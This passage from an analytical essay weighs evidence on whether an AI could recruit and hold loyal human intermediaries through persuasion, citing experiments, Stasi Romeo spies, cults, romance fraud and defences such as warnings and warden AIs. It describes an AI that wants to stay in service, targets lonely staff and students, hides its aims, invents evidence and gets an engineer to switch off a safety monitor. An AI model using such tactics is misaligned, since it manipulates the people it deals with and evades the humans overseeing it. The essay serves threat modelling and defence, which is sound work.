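Monthly conversations are barely enough even if later ones work as well as the first. If the intermediary gets used to the AI's appeals and later conversations add half as much, monthly conversations are no longer enough, but fortnightly ones still are. More frequent conversations could therefore make up for a good deal of habituation. This assumes that the effects of separate conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the questions for future research.

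People will keep talking to an AI for weeks if someone pays them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 84.3 percent of participants in the AI groups completed all 12 conversations over three weeks, on personal matters they had chosen from a list. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian project with much higher dropout. Of the 2,644 people who registered for four weekly conversations about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics, only 814 finished all four. An official who needs an AI assistant for daily work would keep talking to it, at least until the official changed jobs or the employer changed software.

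An AI that used a cover story would also have to remember every false detail it had given, whereas an honest persuader can repeat the same reasons. A person who talked to the AI every two weeks would have about 26 chances a year to notice a contradiction. Good records would help the AI stay consistent, though Luna lost track even of its own attendance policy.

Early evidence on habituation favours the AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They came to see it as closer, more competent and more useful, mainly because they kept using it. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions or knew personal details about them made little difference to these impressions. But five days is a short time in which to tire of a chatbot. This one also wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a position, and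 people can grow fonder of an adviser while becoming harder to persuade.

The Italian project comes closest to testing repeated argument. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed 770 of the people who finished. Each talked to the same AI model about the same topic every week, then rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how far the conversation had changed their opinion. Those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so over the four weeks. Many still said the conversations had changed their opinion to some degree, so people could feel influenced without giving up their position. People who trusted AI more at the start reported more change.

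These results count against the idea that repeated conversation wears down everyone's resistance, but they are weak evidence about a determined persuader. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments and stay on topic, but none to win people over to a particular side. The website encouraged participants to challenge the AI. The AI's replies were only about 100 words long, which would have limited the number of claims it could make, which seems to be the source of AI's advantage. There was also no comparison group that went without the conversations. In any case, an AI could look for people who already trust it instead of trying to wear down those who don't.

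### Opinion as a stand-in for loyalty

Nearly all of these follow-ups measured opinions, feelings or moral judgements. Opinion on a policy is only a proxy for loyalty, because someone can agree with an AI about housing for years without ever being willing to do anything for the AI.

There is little reason to assume that changes in opinion last about as long as changes in behaviour, which makes opinions harder to use as a guide. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between feeling one had learned more and signing the petition was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight strategies. If the effects on opinion and behaviour have different causes, they may also fade at different speeds.

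An intermediary's loyalty could fade more slowly than an opinion. Most participants probably thought little more about the policy they had discussed, whereas an intermediary who carries out a task every week is regularly reminded why they agreed to it. Cognitive dissonance may also lead them to believe in the work. But obeying takes effort and carries risk each time, unlike holding an opinion about a British policy, and an intermediary has a reason to reconsider whenever the effort or risk increases.

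Of these follow-ups, only the second donation decision tested whether people would give real money again, and the effect was undetectable after four and a half months. But people who had already donated may have felt they had done their share. Participants had also spoken to the AI for only about ten minutes and had no ongoing relationship with it.

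## Loyalty built through long contact

Some persuaders have had years instead of ten minutes. In 1959 Margarete Breitbach, a secretary in the West German chancellor's office, agreed to pass on government papers for Herbert Söhler, a property dealer she had met three years earlier. Söhler told her that he was gravely ill, had spied for the Red Army, and needed her to prove her loyalty to Moscow. According to an NZ Herald account of research by the historian Gunnar Take, she told him that she didn't care, because she loved him. Take later worked out from Stasi files that Söhler was actually working for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police.

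Cases like Breitbach's are the best evidence that persuasion can replace shared interests. She took a serious risk for someone whose aims she did not share, because of a relationship he had built for that purpose. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people respond as she did and how long their loyalty lasts.

### Spies recruited through love

Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign branch for most of its existence, thought blackmail was a poor way to secure loyalty. He sent male agents, nicknamed Romeos, to West Germany to court secretaries, who he thought often knew more than the men they worked for. Screening ruled out 99 percent of the men considered for the job, according to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*. *Women Agents in the East German State Security* (Müller-Enbergs and Friis, 2021) reports that bringing a Western target to the point of recruitment could take two or three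 years, or longer. It quotes a Stasi manual that tells recruiters to spend a great deal of time on the woman's interests and problems, and to make her feel like an equal and beloved partner.

When it worked, the loyalty could be very strong. A translator at the American embassy met her Romeo in 1977 and got engaged to him three months later. Over 12 years she gave him thousands of secret documents and never asked what he did with them. At her trial in 1996 she mainly wanted to know whether he had really loved her. Another secretary moved to Warsaw for work, where, separated from her Romeo, she began drinking heavily and confided in an undercover West German agent, who persuaded her to confess. She was still loyal enough to the Romeo to warn him first so that he could escape.

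Nobody knows how many women the Romeos approached, because the Stasi destroyed most of the records after the Berlin Wall fell. Counts of their successes differ. The NZ Herald says that Wolf's agents had placed at least 40 women in the West German government by the end of the 1980s, and that most of the 12 Stasi spies identified in the chancellery were such women. Müller-Enbergs and Friis report that West German counterintelligence exposed 58 secretaries between 1949 and 1987, but that only seven of the 499 agents investigated after reunification were Romeo cases. They think the Western media exaggerated the method. The counts cover different periods and groups, and some of the 58 secretaries may never have had a Romeo. But even the highest count, 58, is small beside the 1,553 agents that the foreign branch had in West Germany in 1988.

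Many attempts also failed. Three Romeos could not win over an interpreter at NATO before a fourth succeeded by posing as a Danish intelligence officer. The CIA says that many women ended the relationship when the man asked them to spy. After some early successes, the programme went so long without another that Wolf ordered a review of what had worked.

A persuader can win someone's love and still not get what he wants from her. Erna Knaupmeier, a widowed telephonist at the chancellery, made sacrifices for Albert Weissbach, one of the first Romeos, but would not deceive her employers for him. Weissbach spent about a year winning her affection and stayed with her until 1962, but seems to have obtained little useful intelligence. When his superiors recalled him, he begged her to follow him to East Germany, and she refused. For months afterwards she paid the rent on his flat and sent him parcels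 and love letters. She also told her employers that he had disappeared, just as she had told them about the relationship when it began.

### What kept spies going

Women who spied out of love stopped when the affair ended, and they usually turned down a replacement Romeo. Breitbach worked with a new handler (the officer who manages a spy) for only a few months. She supplied minor information, then left the chancellery and married a former boyfriend. Kelman's account of identification would predict this, since she had spied for the sake of the relationship.

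In its manual, the Stasi warned handlers that an emotional bond was not enough on its own in the long run, and told them to support it with other motives, such as sympathy for East Germany. Gabriele Gast, one of its best sources, became involved with a Stasi man as a student. She agreed to spy in 1968, joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service five years later, and worked for both sides for 17 years. In 1980 she adopted a disabled son and thought about stopping for his sake, but she continued because she believed that NATO's missile plans threatened world peace. Müller-Enbergs and Friis conclude that her politics proved more durable than the romance. The CIA, in what appears to be an account of the same woman, says that she had fallen in love with the excitement of espionage. In both accounts, she started spying because of the affair but continued because of something she valued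 herself.

Spies seldom act mainly to please another person. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences. The table totals their main motives across the study's three periods.

| Main motive | Number of people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 | 49% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 52 | 25% |
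| Resentment, usually about work | 27 | 13% |
| Wanting to please someone | 19 | 9% |
| Coercion | 5 | 2% |
| Thrills or recognition | 4 | 2% |

Wanting to please someone was at least part of the motive for 40 of the 209, so it more often supports another motive than replaces it. It has also become more common, rising from 6 people who began spying before 1980 to 22 who began after 1989. Most of the 209 did not need persuading to start. Of the 207 whose start is on record, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, only 57 of them by foreign intelligence services and the rest by friends and relatives. About a quarter of the 209 spied for five years or more.

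These figures come from public records of people whom the authorities identified, and spies who escaped notice may have had different motives. Herbig acknowledges that judging which motive mattered most is subjective. A spy who says he acted for money may also have enjoyed the handler's friendship.

Handlers seem to matter a great deal once the spying has begun. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed secrets to Moscow off and on for 15 years, wrote to his handlers like a rejected lover when they failed to reply. "I hate silence," he complained in one letter, and in another he said he was willing to risk his life. An AI handler could answer every message within seconds, at any hour, for as long as the spy wanted to talk.

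Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), argues that CIA officers should rely less on their recruits' weaknesses and more on principles of influence. People feel obliged to return favours, and they like to be consistent with what they have already done. An officer might therefore do someone a small favour, later ask for something trivial such as an internal telephone directory, and gradually work up to secrets. Ideally, the recruit comes to see the officer as perhaps the only person who understands them. Burkett warns that people who spy under coercion tend to do just enough to avoid punishment, and that cutting off a committed spy's money can turn them into someone who spies only for pay.

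The article's main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who went to the Soviet embassy in 1985 to make a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who received him, told Ames that the KGB's only concern was to keep him safe, and asked who might be able to give him away. Ames wrote down the name of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. The persuasion was skillful, but it relied on Ames's fear of arrest, and Moscow went on to pay him an estimated $2.7 million. Burkett writes as a practitioner and offers well-chosen cases, but no figures on how often these methods succeed.

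An AI that courted people itself would avoid one of the Stasi's difficulties. The Stasi used intermediaries, the Romeos, to recruit other intermediaries, and it could not fully control either group. Several Romeos fell in love with the women they were deceiving, and Wolf had to talk Weissbach out of resigning after he lost Knaupmeier.

### Groups that control a person's surroundings

In the 1970s many people believed that the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, could brainwash almost anyone who came to a weekend retreat. Full-time membership was a real sacrifice, because members worked long hours raising money and seeking converts in the street. The sociologist Eileen Barker set out to measure how often people joined full-time. By her later account (Barker 2011), she obtained the complete list of British members, interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight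 hours or more, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. The survey archive BRIN records that the study also covered 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend.

Ten percent of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later, according to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984). In a summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than 25 percent joined for more than a week and 5 percent were still full-time members after one year. According to the same summary, fewer than one in 200 of all visitors to the movement's centres remained two years later. Both reports are second-hand, but in both, about 4 or 5 percent of workshop guests stayed.

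To get this result, the organisers never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. Barker recalled being told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* followed people through a 21-day series of workshops and gave them psychological tests along the way. Of those who began, 71% left after the first two days, 20% left later, and 9% joined the church. Those who joined accepted the church's beliefs no more than those who left late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. This is a correlation in a small group of joiners, and people with weak outside ties may have other traits that make them stay. But it suggests that a persuader can win people's agreement and still lose them to their family and friends.

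During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean interrogators got some captured American airmen to confess on film to dropping "germ bombs". Burkett attributes this to a series of small commitments. A prisoner would first admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then write the admission down, expand on it and defend it. Some came to believe for a time that they had committed war crimes. Burkett says the captors did this without threats or torture, but that is doubtful, because the Air Force research Burkett cites lists isolation, exhaustion and threats among the captors' methods.

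The captors' influence rarely outlasted captivity. When the Korean War ended, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, while several thousand others left as soon as they could. Most of the 21 eventually left China as well. The captors had controlled what the prisoners ate, read and heard, in some cases for years, but well under 1 percent became lasting converts.

An AI that could only talk would have much less control than this. It might gain some control if it screened a person's messages, chose their news, or encouraged them to see less of their friends. But an official with a family and colleagues would still hear from other people every day, and the experience of those who left the church late suggests that this contact matters.

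### Romance fraud and the AI that took part

Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run a fraud known as romance-baiting on an industrial scale. A worker befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks or months, then steers them toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers, and five victims. Losses often reached tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

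The fraudsters use the first few conversations to find out a person's job, family situation, daily schedule and investing experience. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and concentrate on those who seem lonely and eager to talk. The method depends on losing most people early, though Gressel and colleagues do not report how many people the fraudsters contact for each one who pays.

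Victims give up more than almost anyone in a persuasion experiment, but they don't see it as a sacrifice, because they trust the person who recommended the fake platform and expect to get rich. The platform shows them large profits, and the scammers often let them withdraw a little money at first to prove that it works. When victims try to withdraw more, the scammers invent fees and technical problems, and continue until the money runs out or the victim stops paying. Some victims keep paying after relatives or a bank have warned them, perhaps because accepting the warning would mean losing the partner as well as the money. These cases show that trust can make someone stake their savings on a false belief. They are weaker evidence that trust can make someone knowingly act against their own interests.

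Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build this kind of trust. They asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human. One was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that added typos and delays, broke long messages into short ones, and restarted the conversation after a silence. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in the fraudsters' methods. The conversations stayed platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

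Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 percent) installed the app the AI recommended and about four (18 percent) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also reported more trust in the AI than in the human, especially emotional trust, and sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One called it a very good listener and reported feeling heard and understood.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an AI's influence over the course of a relationship, and the result clearly favoured the AI. But the AI led in compliance by only six people. By a standard test for paired results, a lead that small is statistically significant only if nobody installed the human's app without also installing the AI's. The apps also differed (the AI suggested a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game), and ten of the 32 enrolled volunteers dropped out. The trained employees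 probably had less skill and less at stake than real fraudsters. More than half the volunteers also declined a trivial favour for a partner they had talked to every day for a week.

Fraud syndicates already use AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly for translating and polishing messages. None described an AI running the whole fraud, partly because trafficked labour was still cheaper. Managers also kept the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums, for their most skilled people.

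These syndicates are experts in creating false affection, and they manipulate victims over weeks or months to get money. But they don't rely on manipulation to make their own workers obey. They need thousands of people to carry out instructions every day, and they control them with quotas, debts, confinement and threats of violence. Manipulation may cost more than force when the workers cannot leave.

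### Attachment to AI companions

People can become strongly attached to AI systems even when no one is trying to use that attachment. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Users campaigned again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in early 2026. Regular use may be enough to start such feelings, as it was in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment on relationship advice.

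The people in these campaigns acted on behalf of an AI, but also for themselves, because they wanted to keep a companion they valued. An AI that wanted to stay in service would share that interest. It could not assume they would help with anything else, and their affection did not prevent the retirement in 2026.

A lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot sent a user on real-world errands. If the allegation is true, a chatbot got at least one person to do much more than sign a petition or donate a bonus. But this is one side's account of a single case, and we can't tell from it how many people would do the same.

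The people who become attached to an AI may not be those most useful to it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI that wins the devotion of several talented people and gets them to work together, for example to gain a politician's trust or discredit its critics. Security experts and engineers would be ideal for this. But most of the people the commenter had seen declare love for GPT-4o or Claude were older, and about four fifths were women. Young technical men seemed surprisingly resistant. This is one person's impression of who posts online, and a chatbot with a different manner might attract different people.

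### The problem of selection

In all these cases, long contact most strongly affected a small share of people, who were often lonely or had few ties elsewhere.

| | How many responded | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romeo agents | At least 40 women placed in government; number approached unknown | From a few months to decades | The affair ended, or someone exposed them |
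| Unification Church workshops | About 4 or 5 percent of guests stayed | At least one or two years | Most guests left within days |
| Prisoners in Korea | 21 of several thousand refused to go home | Years, for most of the 21 | They chose to leave China |
| Romance fraud | Unknown, after heavy filtering | Weeks or months | The money ran out, or the victim gave up |

The American advisers in Iraq also had long contact, but they had to work with whoever held the post. Casey could not switch from al-Maliki to someone more responsive, whereas a fraudster can move on when a target stops replying. Some of the difference between Casey's failure and the fraudsters' success may therefore come from whom they were trying to persuade rather than from their skill at persuasion.

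The forum essay replies that an AI could try to persuade a very large number of people. It concedes that winning adult converts to a religion is hard, but argues that a god who answers prayers would attract them far more easily. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* (2026), Vinci, a former CIA officer, similarly writes that the KGB concentrated on recruiting powerful individuals, whereas those who run AI influence operations now try to persuade everybody.

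How far a wide net helps depends on how many people could do the job. If each person has a chance q of becoming devoted, and any one of k people would do, the chance of getting at least one is

**P = 1 − (1 − q)^k**

Suppose q is 1 in 200, which is roughly the upper limit on the share of visitors to a Unification Church centre who were still members two years later.

| People who could do the job | Chance of winning at least one |
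|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

An AI that needs someone to rent a building or receive parcels has millions of candidates, and would almost certainly find a devoted one. If it needs the head of a particular agency, it has only one candidate and is very unlikely to succeed. If it needs two particular people at once, the chance falls to about 1 in 40,000. Being more persuasive would raise its chance of winning over each person, perhaps by a lot, but talking to more people would not help when only one person holds the post. Anyone it fails to win over might also report the attempt.

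The formula assumes that people in useful jobs are as responsive as anyone else. They may be less responsive, because people with demanding jobs usually have colleagues, income and status, and often a family. If they were a tenth as responsive, the chance of winning over at least one of 1,000 people would fall from 99 percent to 39 percent.

The Stasi found a partial way around this by looking for people with little status who worked near power. It estimated that about 30 percent of the secretaries in West German parties and government offices were single or divorced. It could get the chancellor's letters by winning over a lonely secretary who typed them. An AI could do the same with assistants, technicians and junior staff, and could approach all of them at once, whereas a Romeo had to court one woman at a time. This would get it documents and access to computer systems, but would help less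 with decisions that only the person in charge can make.

The Stasi also recruited people before they became important. Of the 466 women in its West German network in 1988, 141 were students. An AI could befriend thousands of students, help them with their careers, and wait for some of them to become important. But those who succeeded would gain money, friends and better offers, and would lose much of the isolation that had made them responsive. Gast stayed loyal as she rose through West German intelligence, but by then she had political reasons of her own.

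## Resistance and competing influence

Most guests at the Unification Church's workshops went home without joining, and many secretaries left the "Romeo" agents who asked them to spy. People have several ways of protecting themselves from someone who wants to use them, and they usually have other people to listen to. An AI that relied on persuasion would have to overcome both these defenses and the influence of other people for as long as it needed the intermediary.

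### How people resist

In a 2010 paper, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues called the checks people make on what others tell them "epistemic vigilance". Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the claim fits what they already know. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, argues in the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these checks work fairly well and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. His reasoning is partly evolutionary, since people who regularly lost by listening to others would have stopped listening. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* similarly argues that a short conversation with someone untrusted should rarely change anything important a person does. But it adds that friends and partners probably have much more influence, and that an AI might too if people spent a lot of time with it.

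People have other defences besides checking claims. They become more critical once they recognise a sales attempt. Pressure can make them resist to protect their freedom to choose, a response psychologists call reactance. They may also refuse anything that would plainly harm them. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) sort the ways people resist into avoidance, contesting, biased processing and empowerment. Empowerment means strengthening one's own view, for example by talking to people who share it.

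A better persuader could weaken most of these defences, though not all of them equally.

| Defence | How a better persuader could weaken it | What would still protect the person |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the source | Pose as someone they trust, or give good advice for months first | Asking the real person |
| Checking plausibility | Lie only about things they cannot check | What they have seen for themselves |
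| Recognising a sales attempt | Hide its aim | A warning from someone else |
| Reacting against pressure | Ask gently, and back off when they object | Very little |
| Refusing plain harm | Hide the harm | Refusal, if the harm remains visible |

Intermediaries should be hardest to persuade when an act would clearly harm them, for example by putting them at risk of prison, because persuasion does not reduce the harm itself. The AI would have to hide the risk or persuade them that it was worth taking.

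Hiding an aim can also make a persuader less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 percent of people chose a sponsored product after talking to a chatbot that promoted it. The share was only 40.7 percent when the chatbot was instructed to conceal that it was selling. Current AI seems to be much less persuasive when it has to be subtle, but a more capable system might lose less of its effectiveness.

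### Defences that did little

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether labelling a chatbot as an AI makes it less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one.

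People learned little from the label that they did not already know. In every group, 98 or 99 percent said they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an AI that successfully poses as a human, because a label would then give people new information.

People are also poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues automatically fact-checked the conversations in which AI systems competed with debaters and canvassers. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them.

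These are only correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the falsehoods. They are still worrying, because the methods that make AI persuasive can also make it less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in an experiment with almost 77,000 people, chatbots tended to be less accurate the more facts and evidence they used in their arguments.

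Most participants could not have checked a claim about British policy during the conversation. An official would be harder to fool about how their own department works. The participants in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so they also had less to check a new claim against than people with firm views would.

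Listeners do want reasons, however. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories worked far less well when they could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Halving the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Together with the fact-checking results, this suggests that people want evidence but largely take its accuracy on trust, so an AI could satisfy them with invented evidence.

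No group in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts was clearly immune to the AI's advantage. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of 49 overlapping subgroups, defined by age, politics, personality and other traits. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less). But these leads don't show how persuasive the AI was in absolute terms, since a subgroup could resist everyone and still resist the AI slightly less. All the participants had also volunteered for paid conversations, which a wary person might avoid.

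People might learn from experience which advisers to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others.

| | AI that was always right | AI that was always wrong |
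|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| People never learned the correct answer | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

Trust in the AI tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence that it was wrong. This is good evidence that vigilance depends on feedback, at least over five conversations. But intermediaries often get no feedback. An engineer who switched off a safety monitor because an AI called it faulty might not find out for years whether it was, and an official who followed bad policy advice might never know what would have happened otherwise.

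### Who argued back

The chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand used to talk people out of conspiracy theories did not persuade everyone. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their own reading of the transcripts that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory.

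Some of these people dismissed the chatbot as naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Another did not trust the chatbot's government sources, and some believed that liberals program all chatbots. A few were angry and told it to go away. Wardle and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so it is hard to say how common each reaction was.

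These people were resisting a correction, which suggests they were protecting beliefs that mattered to them, whether or not those beliefs were true. An AI would probably meet similar resistance if it asked a patriotic officer to betray the country. It would meet much less if it posed as a fellow patriot, because it would not seem to threaten anything the officer cared about.

Even people who know that an AI is manipulating them often do not resist. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that flagged a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, and classified the 1,927 messages that people sent while using it. People offered no resistance in about 40 percent of the messages, disputed the chatbot's claims in 28 percent, and tried to steer it in 24 percent, for instance by asking for other options. They questioned its motives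 in fewer than 5 percent.

People who more often went along with the chatbot without resistance shifted further toward its position. Questioning its motives was not reliably linked to which way people moved. These are correlations too, and people who disagreed from the start may simply have argued more.

A clumsy persuader gives people reasons to refuse. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an AI tried to get participants to hand over money. Participants who had taken a short course on how such systems work more often cited the AI's behaviour when they refused, such as that it "kept repeating". A better persuader would avoid repeating itself, so this kind of clue is likely to disappear.

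### Warnings and practice

A warning works better if it tells people what an AI might be trying to do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, some participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their views shifted by only 6.3 points, about half as much as those of the other participants. They also thought of more counterarguments but were hardly any angrier, so the protection seems to have come from closer scrutiny rather than reactance.

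An AI with a secret plan would not disclose its instructions, but a general warning may protect people nearly as well as disclosure would. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the chatbots' persuasive effect by roughly half. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. An employer could therefore give all its staff the same warning without knowing a particular AI's aims.

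Smith and colleagues got the largest reduction by labelling manipulative messages as they arrived, but their interface had access to the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When they tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their software hardly ever agreed with human readers, who agreed only moderately with one another. A real system is therefore unlikely to do as well until someone builds a better detector.

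| Protection | Effect without it | Effect with it | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label identifying the AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | All of it |
| "Sponsored" label and briefing for shoppers | 61.2% chose a sponsored product | 55.5% | About 85%, compared with ordinary search |
| General warning about persuasive AI | Varied by subject | Varied by subject | 54% |
| Disclosure of the AI's aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
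| Live labels based on the AI's own plan | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 22% |

The shopping result shows that warnings don't always work well, even when they reveal that someone is selling. Perhaps shoppers saw little harm in a sponsored product. They valued their choices at least as much as people who chose without persuasion valued theirs.

Inoculation goes further than a warning by letting people practise countering arguments. The theory, which goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, compares weak versions of an argument to a vaccine. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that people first realise that someone could change their mind, then prepare counterarguments. A 2010 meta-analysis found that inoculation protected people even against arguments they had not practised on.

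*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 7,286 people in total, in which inoculation made people better at spotting emotional manipulation. However, it made them better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and videos, which do not adapt when someone objects.

In the running example, persuasion raised s from 1 to 4, which brought the total to 10, above the 9 needed for obedience. A warning that removed half of that gain would lower s to 2.5 and the total to 8.5, and the intermediary would stop obeying even if no one made a better offer. This assumes a warning weakens loyalty as much as it weakens a new opinion. Participants in the experiments received warnings before or during a first conversation. Someone who has trusted an AI for a year may dismiss the warning, as some victims of romance fraud do.

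### When someone argues the other side

Besides warning the intermediary, a rival can make a better offer. Suppose the offer raises b, the gain from deviating, from 6 to 8. The reasons to deviate then total 8 + 3 = 11, more than the persuaded intermediary's total of 10 for complying. The AI would have to raise s from 4 to 5 to keep the person, and raise it again each time the rival improved the offer. The rival could instead raise c by arguing that the work is dangerous or wrong.

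Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether a second AI could help people resist an AI adviser's manipulation. They gave 120 people tasks such as hiring the stronger of two candidates or choosing the fund with the best return. When the adviser had a secret goal of steering participants to a worse choice, it succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. When a second AI read the conversation and privately advised the participant, the success rate fell to 30.4 percent.

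The protecting AI was a weaker model than the one it opposed, which is encouraging for anyone who expects to face a stronger persuader. It helped less in the hiring task, where the reduction could have been due to chance. It also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points.

Hearing both sides can also help people find the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known science and technology. The share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of the same AI. Accuracy barely changed after a conversation with a single AI that argued for one answer (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). That AI defended the wrong answer as often as the right one, so it may have persuaded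 many people in both directions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern with claims about COVID-19.

These debates matched two equally capable AIs, and one had the advantage of arguing for the truth. If an AI seeking an official's loyalty has a good case, a rival may not be able to undo much of its influence, but the rival is a greater threat if the AI relies on lies. Accuracy after the debates was below 60 percent, though, so many people backed the wrong side even after hearing the case for the right one.

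### Why an official is more exposed than a participant

Persuasion experiments usually keep out competing sources of influence. Jones and colleagues, for example, told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded one person who admitted consulting outside sources. Officials, however, ordinarily check with other people as part of their job.

An official who starts to act on an AI's behalf has to explain decisions to superiors and get colleagues to carry them out. Political opponents look for mistakes, and lobbyists bring their own evidence. A husband or wife may notice a change long before anyone at work does. Any of these people could counter the AI's influence without out-arguing it, because they only have to raise enough doubt, or offer enough, to change the official's mind once.

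Suppose five people who might challenge an official's loyalty to an AI each have a 10 percent chance in any month of changing the official's mind. If their chances are independent, the AI has a 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, chance of keeping the official's loyalty for one month, and about a 21 percent chance of keeping it for three. Colleagues often share the same opinions, so real chances would not be independent, and some officials have nobody who would challenge them. The AI could also win the official back. But a risk that is small in a ten-minute conversation adds up over the months an AI would need someone in office.

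Officials increasingly have their own AI advisers. An adviser separate from the persuader might protect an official, as the second AI protected Wachowiak and colleagues' participants, or it might be persuaded too and end up helping the persuader. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop may be due to chance.

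An official may be worse off with an adviser that gives in to a persuader than with no adviser. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan, in which a second AI joined a conversation with a persuasive one. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI came to agree with the persuader than when it argued back. A persuader that controlled both systems could stage this agreement, and the official would then count one source as two, which is the mistake in Levy and colleagues' model.

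### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object that persuasion experiments seldom ask people to act against their interests. People lose nothing by changing their opinion about housing, and many give to charity without persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at getting people to act against their interests. If they are right, the AI's lead over debaters and canvassers is weak evidence that it could get an official to risk prison.

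The best reply is that a persuader can change what people think is in their interest. Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study were supposed to maximise their returns, but the AI often led them to a fund that paid its broker a high fee. Some would probably have chosen badly anyway, and the study can't show how many because nobody made the decision without an AI. But Sabour and colleagues' experiment, which had a neutral assistant for comparison, also suggests that AI can lead people to act against their interests. Victims of romance fraud lose far more than the participants in these studies because they think they are getting rich.

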